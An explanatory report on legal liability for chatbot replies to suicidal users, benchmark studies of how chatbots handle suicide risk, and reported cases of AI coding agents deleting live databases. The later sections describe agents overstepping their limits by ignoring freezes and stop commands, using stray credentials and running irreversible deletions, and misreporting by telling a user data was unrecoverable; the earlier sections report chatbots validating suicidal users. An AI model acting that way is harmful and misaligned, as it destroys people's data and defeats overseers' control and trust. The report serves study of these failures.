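On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway took a similar approach in Garcia's lawsuit. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned its ideas or expressions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. She also kept Google and Character's two founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented Garcia, says the founders stayed in because of their personal involvement in the app.

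Character Technologies had also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims. Conway accepted that users may have a right to receive information, according to eDiscovery Today (2026), but did not decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The question before her, as in Starbuck's lawsuit against Google, was only whether the case could go ahead. The settlement ended the lawsuit before an appeal court could review her decision, which other courts do not have to follow.

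Some features are clearly design rather than expression, such as an app's failure to check a user's age. An answer that agrees with a suicidal user is much harder to classify, because it consists of words, but the developer's training and instructions made those words probable. If courts count everything that affects the output as design, almost any harmful sentence could become a product defect. But a company could train a chatbot to flatter suicidal users and face little liability if courts treat the whole output as speech.

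Of the four kinds of failure, supplying dangerous information may be the hardest to distinguish from speech, because a book can contain the same facts, although it does not adapt them to a reader who has just described a plan. Failure to recognise a crisis during role-play fits a design claim better, because a family can name a missing safeguard.

### Why transcripts seldom settle the cause

A complete transcript is unusually good evidence of what the user and the chatbot wrote, and when. To prove that a defect caused a death, a family must also show that the defect produced the harmful replies and that those replies contributed to the death.

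Experts can partly test the first link. OpenAI could load the same conversation into the same version of the model, run it 100 times under the old instructions and 100 times under the new ones, and count the harmful replies. If it found five harmful replies under the old instructions and 60 under the new, the change would clearly matter. This test requires the original model, the system prompt and any stored memories, most of which only the company has. eDiscovery Today says it can be hard to tie a particular output to a particular design flaw, and expects the main dispute to be over the exchange of evidence before trial. The test would not show how the user might have responded to different replies.

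California law asks whether something was a substantial factor in the harm, which means more than a trivial factor but not necessarily the only one. Prior illness therefore doesn't automatically defeat a claim. But a jury may still have to consider whether the person would have died anyway. A transcript shows only what happened, and nobody can rerun events without the chatbot to find out.

Adam's parents say that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold after OpenAI changed its instructions in February. The change may have led him to use the chatbot more, but, as with delusions, heavier use can also be a sign of worsening illness. Both explanations can be true, and one person's chat records cannot show how much each contributed.

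The number of cases does not establish whether chatbots cause suicides either. If 500 million people used a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 died by suicide each year, 50,000 users would die in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of them would have talked to it in their last weeks, some about suicide. If the chatbot saved some people and harmed others, the total could still be 50,000.

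Comparisons between groups could help, as they do in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. Let R be the risk of suicide among people who received harmful replies, divided by the risk among otherwise similar people who did not. Then

share of deaths in the first group due to the replies = (R − 1)/R

If R were 1.5, the replies would account for a third of the deaths, but any family whose only evidence was this figure would lose under the usual civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. The share exceeds half only when R is above 2. Nobody has measured R for chatbots, and finding similar people to compare would be difficult, because those who discuss suicide with a chatbot were probably already at higher risk. The formula also treats a death that the replies hastened as one that would have happened anyway.

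Evidence from outside the conversation can strengthen or weaken an individual case. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. This distinguishes his case from Adam's and weakens one obvious alternative explanation for his death. But many people who die by suicide have no recorded diagnosis, and a teenager may hide distress from family and friends.

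Excerpts also need context. Mathias's father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Eudaimonia is an ancient Greek term for living well, so the count alone suggests a long philosophical discussion, which could have been harmless. The chatbot's alleged answers to Mathias's question about killing himself matter far more.

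A transcript comes closest to showing that a chatbot caused harm when it records a specific step that the user was about to take and then dropped. If Adam wanted someone to find a sign of his plans, and gave up the idea because ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out, then without that request a family member might have seen the sign and stepped in. His parents would still have to show that he followed the advice and that someone would have found the sign in time.

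## Testing and restraining chatbots when a user is suicidal

Families suing OpenAI argue that ChatGPT should have recognised the danger and acted on it. To do so, a chatbot has to detect risk in a message, connect it with earlier messages, reply suitably and direct the user to human help. Some products can also alert a parent or friend.

### How common these conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that the first figure meant 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more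 than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had not changed, that would be more than 1.35 million people a week.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures a lot, and the figures don't measure how ChatGPT replied. But at this scale, even a low failure rate affects many people. If ChatGPT responded well to 99.9% of those 1.35 million people, 1,350 a week would still get a bad reply.

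Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its models fail in real conversations about self-harm and suicide. In more than 1,000 test conversations on these subjects, the company's automated grader judged 91% of replies from an updated GPT-5 acceptable, up from 77% for the August version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

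### Detecting risk in one message

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, and separate classifiers block replies that break its safety rules. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some content got through because the classifiers rated it as less serious than it was.

Making a detector more sensitive produces more false alarms. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are at risk, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will find 1,350 people at risk and raise 9,985 false alarms. Only about 12% of its warnings will be right. A less sensitive detector might catch 70% and wrongly flag 0.1%. About half of its warnings would be right, but it would miss 450 people at risk instead of 150.

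Suicidal thoughts are harder to detect when they are expressed indirectly. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a test in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. Mental health staff also miss signs of risk. Of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had rated 88% as at low or no immediate risk at the last contact.

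A request framed as fiction can completely hide a user's risk of suicide, because a novelist and a suicidal person may send the same message and a chatbot can't check which of them is writing. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, treats role-play and claims to be doing research as a weak point in current safeguards.

### Detecting risk across a conversation

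OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a hotline number when a user first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules. Two months later, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

The length of a conversation is only part of the problem. Peart and colleagues wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend, and added five remarks that together suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The user made all five remarks in the last message in one version, and one every five turns in the other. The two versions were equally long, so length alone could not explain a difference in the final reply. Support workers decided how strong a response each case needed,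 from gently suggesting help to putting the user's safety before the task.

| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | Suggested some support, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

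When the remarks were spread out, four of the six models responded far more weakly, although the support workers hardly lowered their expectations. Peart and colleagues suggest that the difference between companies may come from their guidelines, but they did not test this. Anthropic asks Claude to protect interests that the user has not raised, while OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user asked for.

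None of the remarks stated a plan for suicide, so the study measures how well the models attend to distress more than how well they handle an acute crisis. The researchers also tested the models without system prompts, reasoning or the classifiers used with a commercial chatbot.

In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao respond to suicide risk. They wrote eight sets of five messages in which the danger gradually became clear, and gave each set to each chatbot in three ways. When they sent each message without the earlier ones, the chatbots recommended suitable help in time in 10 of 24 cases. In a normal conversation, the chatbots did so in 12 cases. When the researchers put the user's messages so far into one prompt and told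 the chatbots to consider all of them, they did so in 21.

The instruction may explain some of that improvement. The sample is also small, and ChatGPT did no worse in a normal conversation than with the combined prompt. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can have all the warning signs in its context and fail to use them, and that software could help by collecting them in one place.

OpenAI has introduced something similar for risks that emerge across separate chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes on earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and the system keeps them for a limited time. OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates,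 so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

### Companion apps and role-play

Researchers at Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, and the research group FAR.AI tested chatbot products as the public uses them in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). They had a language model play six suicidal people, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, in 960 conversations of 20 turns. Half of the conversations were about suicidal thoughts and half about a plan. Another model marked harmful behaviour by the chatbots, such as validating hopelessness or discouraging contact with other people.

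At least five harmful instances occurred in 10.0% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% with GPT-5.5, 35.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.5% with Grok 4.3. The figure was 76.7% for the companion app Replika and between 85.0% and 92.5% for three Character.AI characters. The character presented as a therapist was the worst of the three. When the teenagers expressed suicidal thoughts without a plan, the companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful instances per conversation, against 4.2 for the general chatbots.

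Role-play could explain the companion apps' results but not Grok's. The researchers could not separate the effects of prompts, training and product design. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour, but the researchers reported no check of the judge model's verdicts on actual conversations. The large gaps between products are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Choosing a reply

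Early tests mostly checked whether a chatbot would answer a dangerous question. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compiled 30 questions related to suicide, and clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly. The team put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies, according to Euronews (2025). The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* reports that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions with very low risk, and that all three chatbots declined those with very high risk. Their answers to the questions in between were inconsistent.

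In March 2026 some of the same researchers put the questions to newer models from five companies (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). They collected 15,000 replies from the public websites and 15,000 through the developer interfaces, which other companies use to build products on the models. Direct answers made up 4.6% of replies to very-high-risk questions on the websites and 24.8% through the developer interfaces. For high-risk questions the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. A game or homework app built on a well-known model may therefore be less safe than that model's own website.

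A direct answer isn't always harmful, however. When a user asked for advice about suicidal thoughts, the study counted giving a crisis number as a direct answer and would have counted a flat refusal as indirect.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether a reply contains what a clinician would want. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and set weighted criteria for a good final reply. The median score among 25 models was 71.4%, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step towards help. Of these replies, 18% offered no route to human help.

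Scores were lower for conversations with several turns (68.5%) than for single messages (74.2%). Nearly all of the longer conversations had only three user messages, so the scores are weak evidence about conversations that last for weeks. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) covered a wider range of mental health problems and found that risk in nine chatbots typically built up over several turns.

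*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It tested 33 models, many with several settings, in 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or none of these. The leading models scored above 95 out of 100 for handling risk. Scores averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, which involves asking about the person's situation. The lowest score for exploring the risk was 22.1. GPT-4o played the patients. The researchers could compare its messages only with those of real users who were not at risk, so people in a crisis may write quite differently from the simulated patients.

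K-Bench also found that more reasoning brought no improvement on average. In September 2025 OpenAI had announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Sending them there may still help if those models have better safety training.

### When the user declines help

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after a chatbot suggests a crisis line. In each of 2,550 scripted conversations, a user told one of 17 chatbots about suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help, 99.7% of the time in their first reply.

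After that, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. The chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. When one user said they would rather keep talking to Claude Opus 5, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere."

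How often a chatbot repeats a referral is, by itself, a poor measure of safety. The Claude models seldom repeated the referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. Volunteers trained in suicide prevention learn to find out what stops a person from seeking help, but only 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help asked about this. A chatbot that asked might have responded better when Alice Carrier wrote that crisis lines didn't help.

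Saltz and Leibowicz note that some users have reasons to avoid a crisis line, such as fear of the police or of being held in hospital against their will. They also warn that ending a conversation could amount to abandoning someone in a crisis. Liu and colleagues counted an abrupt ending without a safe alternative as a major error. Carrier's mother wants a court to order that the chatbot end the conversation automatically. That would stop it from supplying dangerous information or encouragement later on, but it could also leave a person with nobody else to talk to. A system could instead refuse the dangerous part of a request, stop any role-play and keep talking while it helps the user reach someone. Whether this saves more lives is unknown, because these tests all used scripted or simulated users and could not measure what a person did next.

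Some real users say that chatbots have helped them. Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Of these users, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These are people's own judgements and can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, but they suggest that blocking all such conversations would deprive some people of help.

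### Alerting a parent or friend

ChatGPT has had parental controls since September 2025. If a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can receive an alert when the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also blocks more content for users it knows to be under 18. Neither measure gives much protection to a teenager who gives a false age and uses an unlinked account.

ChatGPT lets adults name one person to be alerted if they seem to be at serious risk of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The contact must first accept an invitation. If the system detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A trained reviewer then decides whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to make that decision within an hour. The alert gives a general reason for concern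 but includes no messages from the chat.

Human review reduces false alarms, and the lack of a transcript protects privacy, but an hour can be too long in an emergency. The feature also works only if the user has already chosen someone, which an isolated person may be unable or unwilling to do. A user who fears an alert may stop telling the chatbot the truth. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

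### Legal duties

A New York law that took effect in November 2025 obliges the developers of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to notice and respond when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to point that user to crisis services. A California law in force since January 2026 requires them to maintain a protocol for such cases that includes referral to crisis services.

These duties focus on referral, the step that general chatbots already handle best. Every chatbot that Nepal and colleagues tested gave a referral, and large differences appeared only after the user declined it, a situation the laws do not address. Peart and colleagues point out that both laws apply only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so they do not cover distress that emerges indirectly.

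Even a basic duty to refer users to crisis services could make a real difference for companion apps. In the Singapore tests, these apps made such referrals 5.4% of the time when users expressed suicidal thoughts without a plan, compared with 82.9% for general chatbots. The tests used Singaporean characters and do not show whether the apps comply with New York or California law.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers some generative AI services, but general-purpose chatbots have so far fallen outside its definitions. If the government closes that gap, the chatbots' providers will have to deal with content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm.

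## How AI agents delete live data

The reported cases in which AI agents deleted live data tend to follow the same pattern.

### The usual chain of causes

A company that runs software normally separates its live system, called production, from a copy for testing, often called staging. Production holds the data that the business and its customers depend on. A typical deletion begins while the agent is doing ordinary work on the test copy or the program's code. Something fails, and the agent guesses the cause without checking. It has, or finds, a credential that gives much more access than the task requires, and uses it to run a command that erases live data. The command takes effect at once, and nobody has to approve it.

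Some of these steps involve an error by the model, some a fault in the set-up, and several involve both:

| Step | Error by the model | Fault in the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary task meets an obstacle | usually none | error messages may suggest a dangerous fix |
| The agent guesses at the state of the system | it does not check | test and live systems look alike or share data |
| It uses a credential with too much power | it takes one meant for another purpose | the credential is within reach and allows too much |
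| It runs an irreversible command | it deletes something nobody asked it to delete | the command has no delay or undo |
| Nothing stops the command | none | no approval is needed, and backups sit with the original |

Data is permanently lost only when several steps fail together, so each party can blame a step that someone else controlled. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such cases "tool failures" and not really agent failures. Madden was writing for Prisma, which makes database tools and was promoting a new version as the solution. Poor tools explain how one small error can empty a database, but not fully why an agent would delete something nobody had asked it to touch.

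Error messages are part of that explanation. Madden points out that when a database tool blocks a risky command, its error message often includes instructions for overriding the block, for example "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". The message enters the agent's context, which makes the agent likely to use that flag in its next command. Madden blames this for a reported case in which an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables. The project's settings file pointed to the production database, and the tool did not check for this.

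Training may add to the problem. A model rewarded when its code runs without errors learns to get past errors, and sometimes the quickest way is to delete whatever causes them. Nobody has tested whether this caused any of the deletions described here.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app on Replit by describing what he wanted in plain language, which is called vibe coding. Replit advertised itself as "The safest place for vibe coding", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). After Lemkin had spent nine days and more than 100 hours on the app, Replit's agent deleted a database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's own account.

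Lemkin had ordered a freeze, which meant the agent could not change anything without his permission. SaaStr says he gave it eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register quotes the same number from a video in which Lemkin also complained that the agent had added 4,000 fictional people to a database, so some of the warnings may have been about that.

The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and Replit had no setting to enforce it. Lemkin resumed work after the deletion and tried another freeze on 20 July. He wrote on X that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one, and seconds after he posted, the agent broke the freeze again.

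The obstacle in this case was a set of database queries that returned nothing. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" and ran destructive commands, but the word "panicked" comes from the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence of why it acted. It is better documented that the app's preview and live versions used the same database, which Lemkin had not known. The agent therefore did not have to look for a stronger credential, and a command that would have been harmless on a test copy reached the real records.

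Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and that this was unacceptable and should never be possible. Most details of the freeze, however, come only from Lemkin.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. But on 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. Replit had offered this function for about two months. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), a post by the company that supplied Replit's databases, explains that each checkpoint included the database's state as well as the code. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide also said a rollback would undo database changes.

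SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Deleting a database is often permanent, so a model without information about this product would be likely to answer "this cannot be undone". The false answer could have done more harm than the deletion. According to Soto, the supplier typically kept a database's history for up to seven days, so the data might have become unrecoverable if Lemkin had believed the agent for longer than that. Lemkin told Fortune he now knew better and would have challenged the agent's answer.

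### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. News reports gave conflicting descriptions of the credential the agent used, but two first-hand accounts settle most of the details. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab at the hosting company Railway, describes what Railway's systems received.

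The agent was doing a routine task on the test copy when it found that two credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway's servers, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to send the command and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control their Railway services. The volume held the production database, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

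Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that the same token could delete volumes, and that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab disagrees that every token was all-powerful. Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, such as staging. Crane's token covered the whole account, the broadest access available. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and tended to produce tokens with more access than the work required.

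Both accounts therefore describe a token that could delete live data and was stored where the agent could read it. They differ on whether Crane could have made a safer one, and each is partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists were limited in where they worked, but Crane also wanted limits on what a token could do. A token for a single project might still have been able to delete that project's database. A token restricted to the test environment would probably have prevented the loss, if it could also have handled the domains.

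When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This may not be the real cause, but it fits the command, which identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits that did not show it was live.

The agent also quoted the safety rules it had broken. One of them, which Crane says matches Cursor's published instructions, prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user had not requested. The agent did not use Git, a program for tracking versions of code, to delete the volume, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, though its purpose clearly did.

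Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. The backups that Crane relied on were stored in the volume itself and appeared to have been deleted with it. The most recent copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

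Crane's widely shared post dates from this point, so readers who saw only the post would think the data was lost. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". Railway keeps separate backups at another site in case of hardware failures and disasters, whether or not a customer sets up any. According to Abdelwahab, the API deletion had also made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's website. PocketOS and its customers still suffered days of disruption and a great deal of manual work.

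### A live database in place of a disposable one

On 28 July 2026 an agent emptied a database by running `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure and whose name doesn't suggest deletion. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that a developer had connected the agent, Claude Opus 5, to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair problems on its own.

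For this kind of comparison, older versions of Prisma may require a second, disposable database, called a shadow database. Prisma erases everything in it, then rebuilds the structure by replaying a saved list of past changes. Madden explains that Prisma erases the data without asking for confirmation because the shadow database is supposed to contain nothing of value. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

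The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with its users, reviews and likes. Two tables were not recreated, even empty, because the saved list of changes was out of date and did not include them. Within minutes the agent stopped to check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

The agent at PocketOS had taken a credential from an unrelated file, but in this case the developer had given the agent full access. Approving each command might not have helped, because a person who sees the word "diff" expects a comparison and would have had to notice that one address in a long command was wrong. Prisma's documentation warned against using the same address for both databases, but the software did not enforce the warning.

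The story comes from a single Reddit user, whom the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists as the source of the original report, but the technical explanation is consistent with how Prisma works.

### Wrong paths, linked backups and inherited access

A deletion can also go wrong because of an error in the path, the part of a command that specifies which folder to delete. One user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that it had wiped an entire drive instead of a single folder. This is the same kind of error as leaving `tmp` off the end of `rm -r shop/tmp`, which would delete the whole `shop` folder.

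The operator of DataTalksClub, a platform for online courses, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had wiped the platform's production database using Terraform. Terraform creates and removes servers, databases and other infrastructure according to a written plan, and a single command can remove many parts of a system. According to the post, quoted in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, the command wiped two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards, along with the automatic snapshots. As at PocketOS, the backups depended on the system they were meant to protect. This is also one person's account, though people rarely invent stories that make their own set-up look careless.

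An agent can get access through a person's account as well as from a stray token. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro reportedly inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to production, and took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Amazon disputes this and says that a person caused the outage by setting up the access incorrectly. Both versions could describe the same event, because a person can mistakenly give an agent too much access and the agent can then make an error in using it. A system that checks only which account sent a command cannot distinguish the engineer from the agent.

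In the most recent case, which comes from outside the software industry, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an upcoming season of a Swedish reality competition in October 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says the agent was working unsupervised with access to the production server, and that the loss came weeks before the planned release. Both outlets present the agent's role as reported, not established.

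If the account is right, the edited season would be harder to reconstruct than a customer database. PocketOS's clients could piece bookings together from payments and emails in other systems. Editing a season involves months of decisions about what to cut and how to order the rest, and editors would have to make those decisions again even if the raw footage survived.

### Stop commands that failed

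Wang and colleagues distinguish cases where nobody could intervene in time from cases where someone intervened but failed. Lemkin learned after the fact that his data had been deleted. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so nobody could realistically have stopped it.

Even a longer deletion leaves a person little time to stop it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 468 files per second. A person who took ten seconds to notice and press a key would lose nearly 4,700 files. The claim rests on one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted.

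Other agents carried on even after users objected. Crane writes that in December 2025 a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" to a Cursor agent, which acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. It had deleted files and shut down running programs. A member of Cursor's team publicly blamed a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to let the agent read but not change anything until the user approves. Crane tells this story second-hand, as part of a case against Cursor, but the team member's admission makes it more credible.

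Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported a similar case in early 2026, for which her account is the only source. She said an agent kept deleting emails from her inbox after she had sent it messages telling it to stop.

A typed "stop", like Lemkin's freeze, is text in the model's context rather than an off switch. The model normally processes the message only the next time it runs, which may be after the current command has finished. Closing the program that carries out the agent's commands is more reliable, because the model's output then has no effect.

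Stopping an agent's command can come too late if the damage happens on another computer, because it does not reverse what a remote server has already done. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes asking Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to fix a problem with administrator access to an app. The agent seemed unable to connect to the app's online database, so the user stopped the command, then discovered that the database was empty. The agent's explanation was that it had accidentally deleted all the tables while trying to reset the administrator's password. That explanation is uncertain, as is the rest of the account, which comes only from the user. The user, who had only a few active clients, had to recover the information by hand.

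### How people make the same mistakes

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer, antjanlaban, lost a production database through the same API command. Two volumes were attached at the same place, which stopped the database from starting. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one of them, but chose the one with the live data. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) writes "I deleted the wrong one" and does not mention an agent.

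That case had most of the same steps: an obstacle, a deletion meant to fix it, a mistake about which volume was which, and a command that took effect immediately. People also made this kind of mistake with Prisma before agents did. Madden says that when older versions found a database in a state they could not handle, they suggested a command that wipes the whole database, and users followed the suggestion.

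In one Railway case, the customer meant to delete a volume but chose the wrong one, whereas in the other, the agent at PocketOS had no instruction to delete anything. The agent was wrong both to choose deletion as the remedy and to assume that only the test copy would be affected.

Abdelwahab argues that agents work faster than human operators, take more steps, and act in ways less closely tied to what someone asked for. They are also often poor at telling a test system from a live one. Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) similarly says that a person hesitates before running a bad command, while an agent goes on to its next tool call.

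Railway had a reason to make this argument, since the alternative was to blame its own API. The evidence for it is also mixed. The earlier customer either did not hesitate or hesitated and still chose wrongly, and the agent in the July 2026 case did stop and report the damage. Nobody has compared how often people and agents delete the wrong thing when given the same task and access.

Because agents work faster than people, a company that hands them more work can suffer more accidents even if each command is less likely to go wrong. Suppose an administrator runs ten deletion commands a week and picks the wrong target once in 5,000 commands. That is one serious mistake in almost ten years. Agents running 500 such commands a week with the same error rate would make one about every ten weeks. If they were ten times as careful as the administrator, they would still make one about every two years.

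Long-standing weaknesses can also become dangerous when a company gives an agent access to its system, even if nothing else about the system changes. A forgotten token in an old file does little harm while nobody looks for it, and a colleague who found Crane's domain token would probably have asked before using it on a database. An agent can search a whole project in seconds and use a token it finds to finish its task without asking.

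The person in charge may also know less than past administrators did. Abdelwahab notes that many customers now come to Railway through an agent, and that their experience varies much more than that of the engineers Railway was built for. Lemkin, like many people who use such tools, had no particular reason to suspect that Replit's preview and live versions shared a database, though an experienced developer would probably have asked.

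The two deletions also became public in different ways, which affects the comparison. A Railway employee told the earlier customer that the deletion was permanent, and the thread closed automatically after nobody replied. Railway later described off-site backups, which suggests that the data might have been recoverable, but the thread doesn't mention them. The PocketOS deletion involved the same command, but an AI agent ran it and wrote a confession, and PocketOS's founder publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway recovered that data within days and then gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as deletions on its website.

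## What limits the damage an agent can do to data

An instruction such as "do not change anything" makes a destructive command less likely, but a missing permission makes the command fail.

### Instructions and permissions

Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of obeying a freeze at each step. If the steps are independent, its chance of obeying it for all 1,000 steps of a task is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent whose database account can only read records cannot use that account to delete them, whatever the model outputs.

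Wording instructions more carefully helps only up to a point. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety tests, explains that coding agents tend to assume an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. Nobody can list in advance every action that should be prohibited. In one case at OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The agent could not find those names, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code.

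A model can also break a rule it has recognised. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that analyses of the model's internals indicate it is aware at the time that it is breaking a rule.

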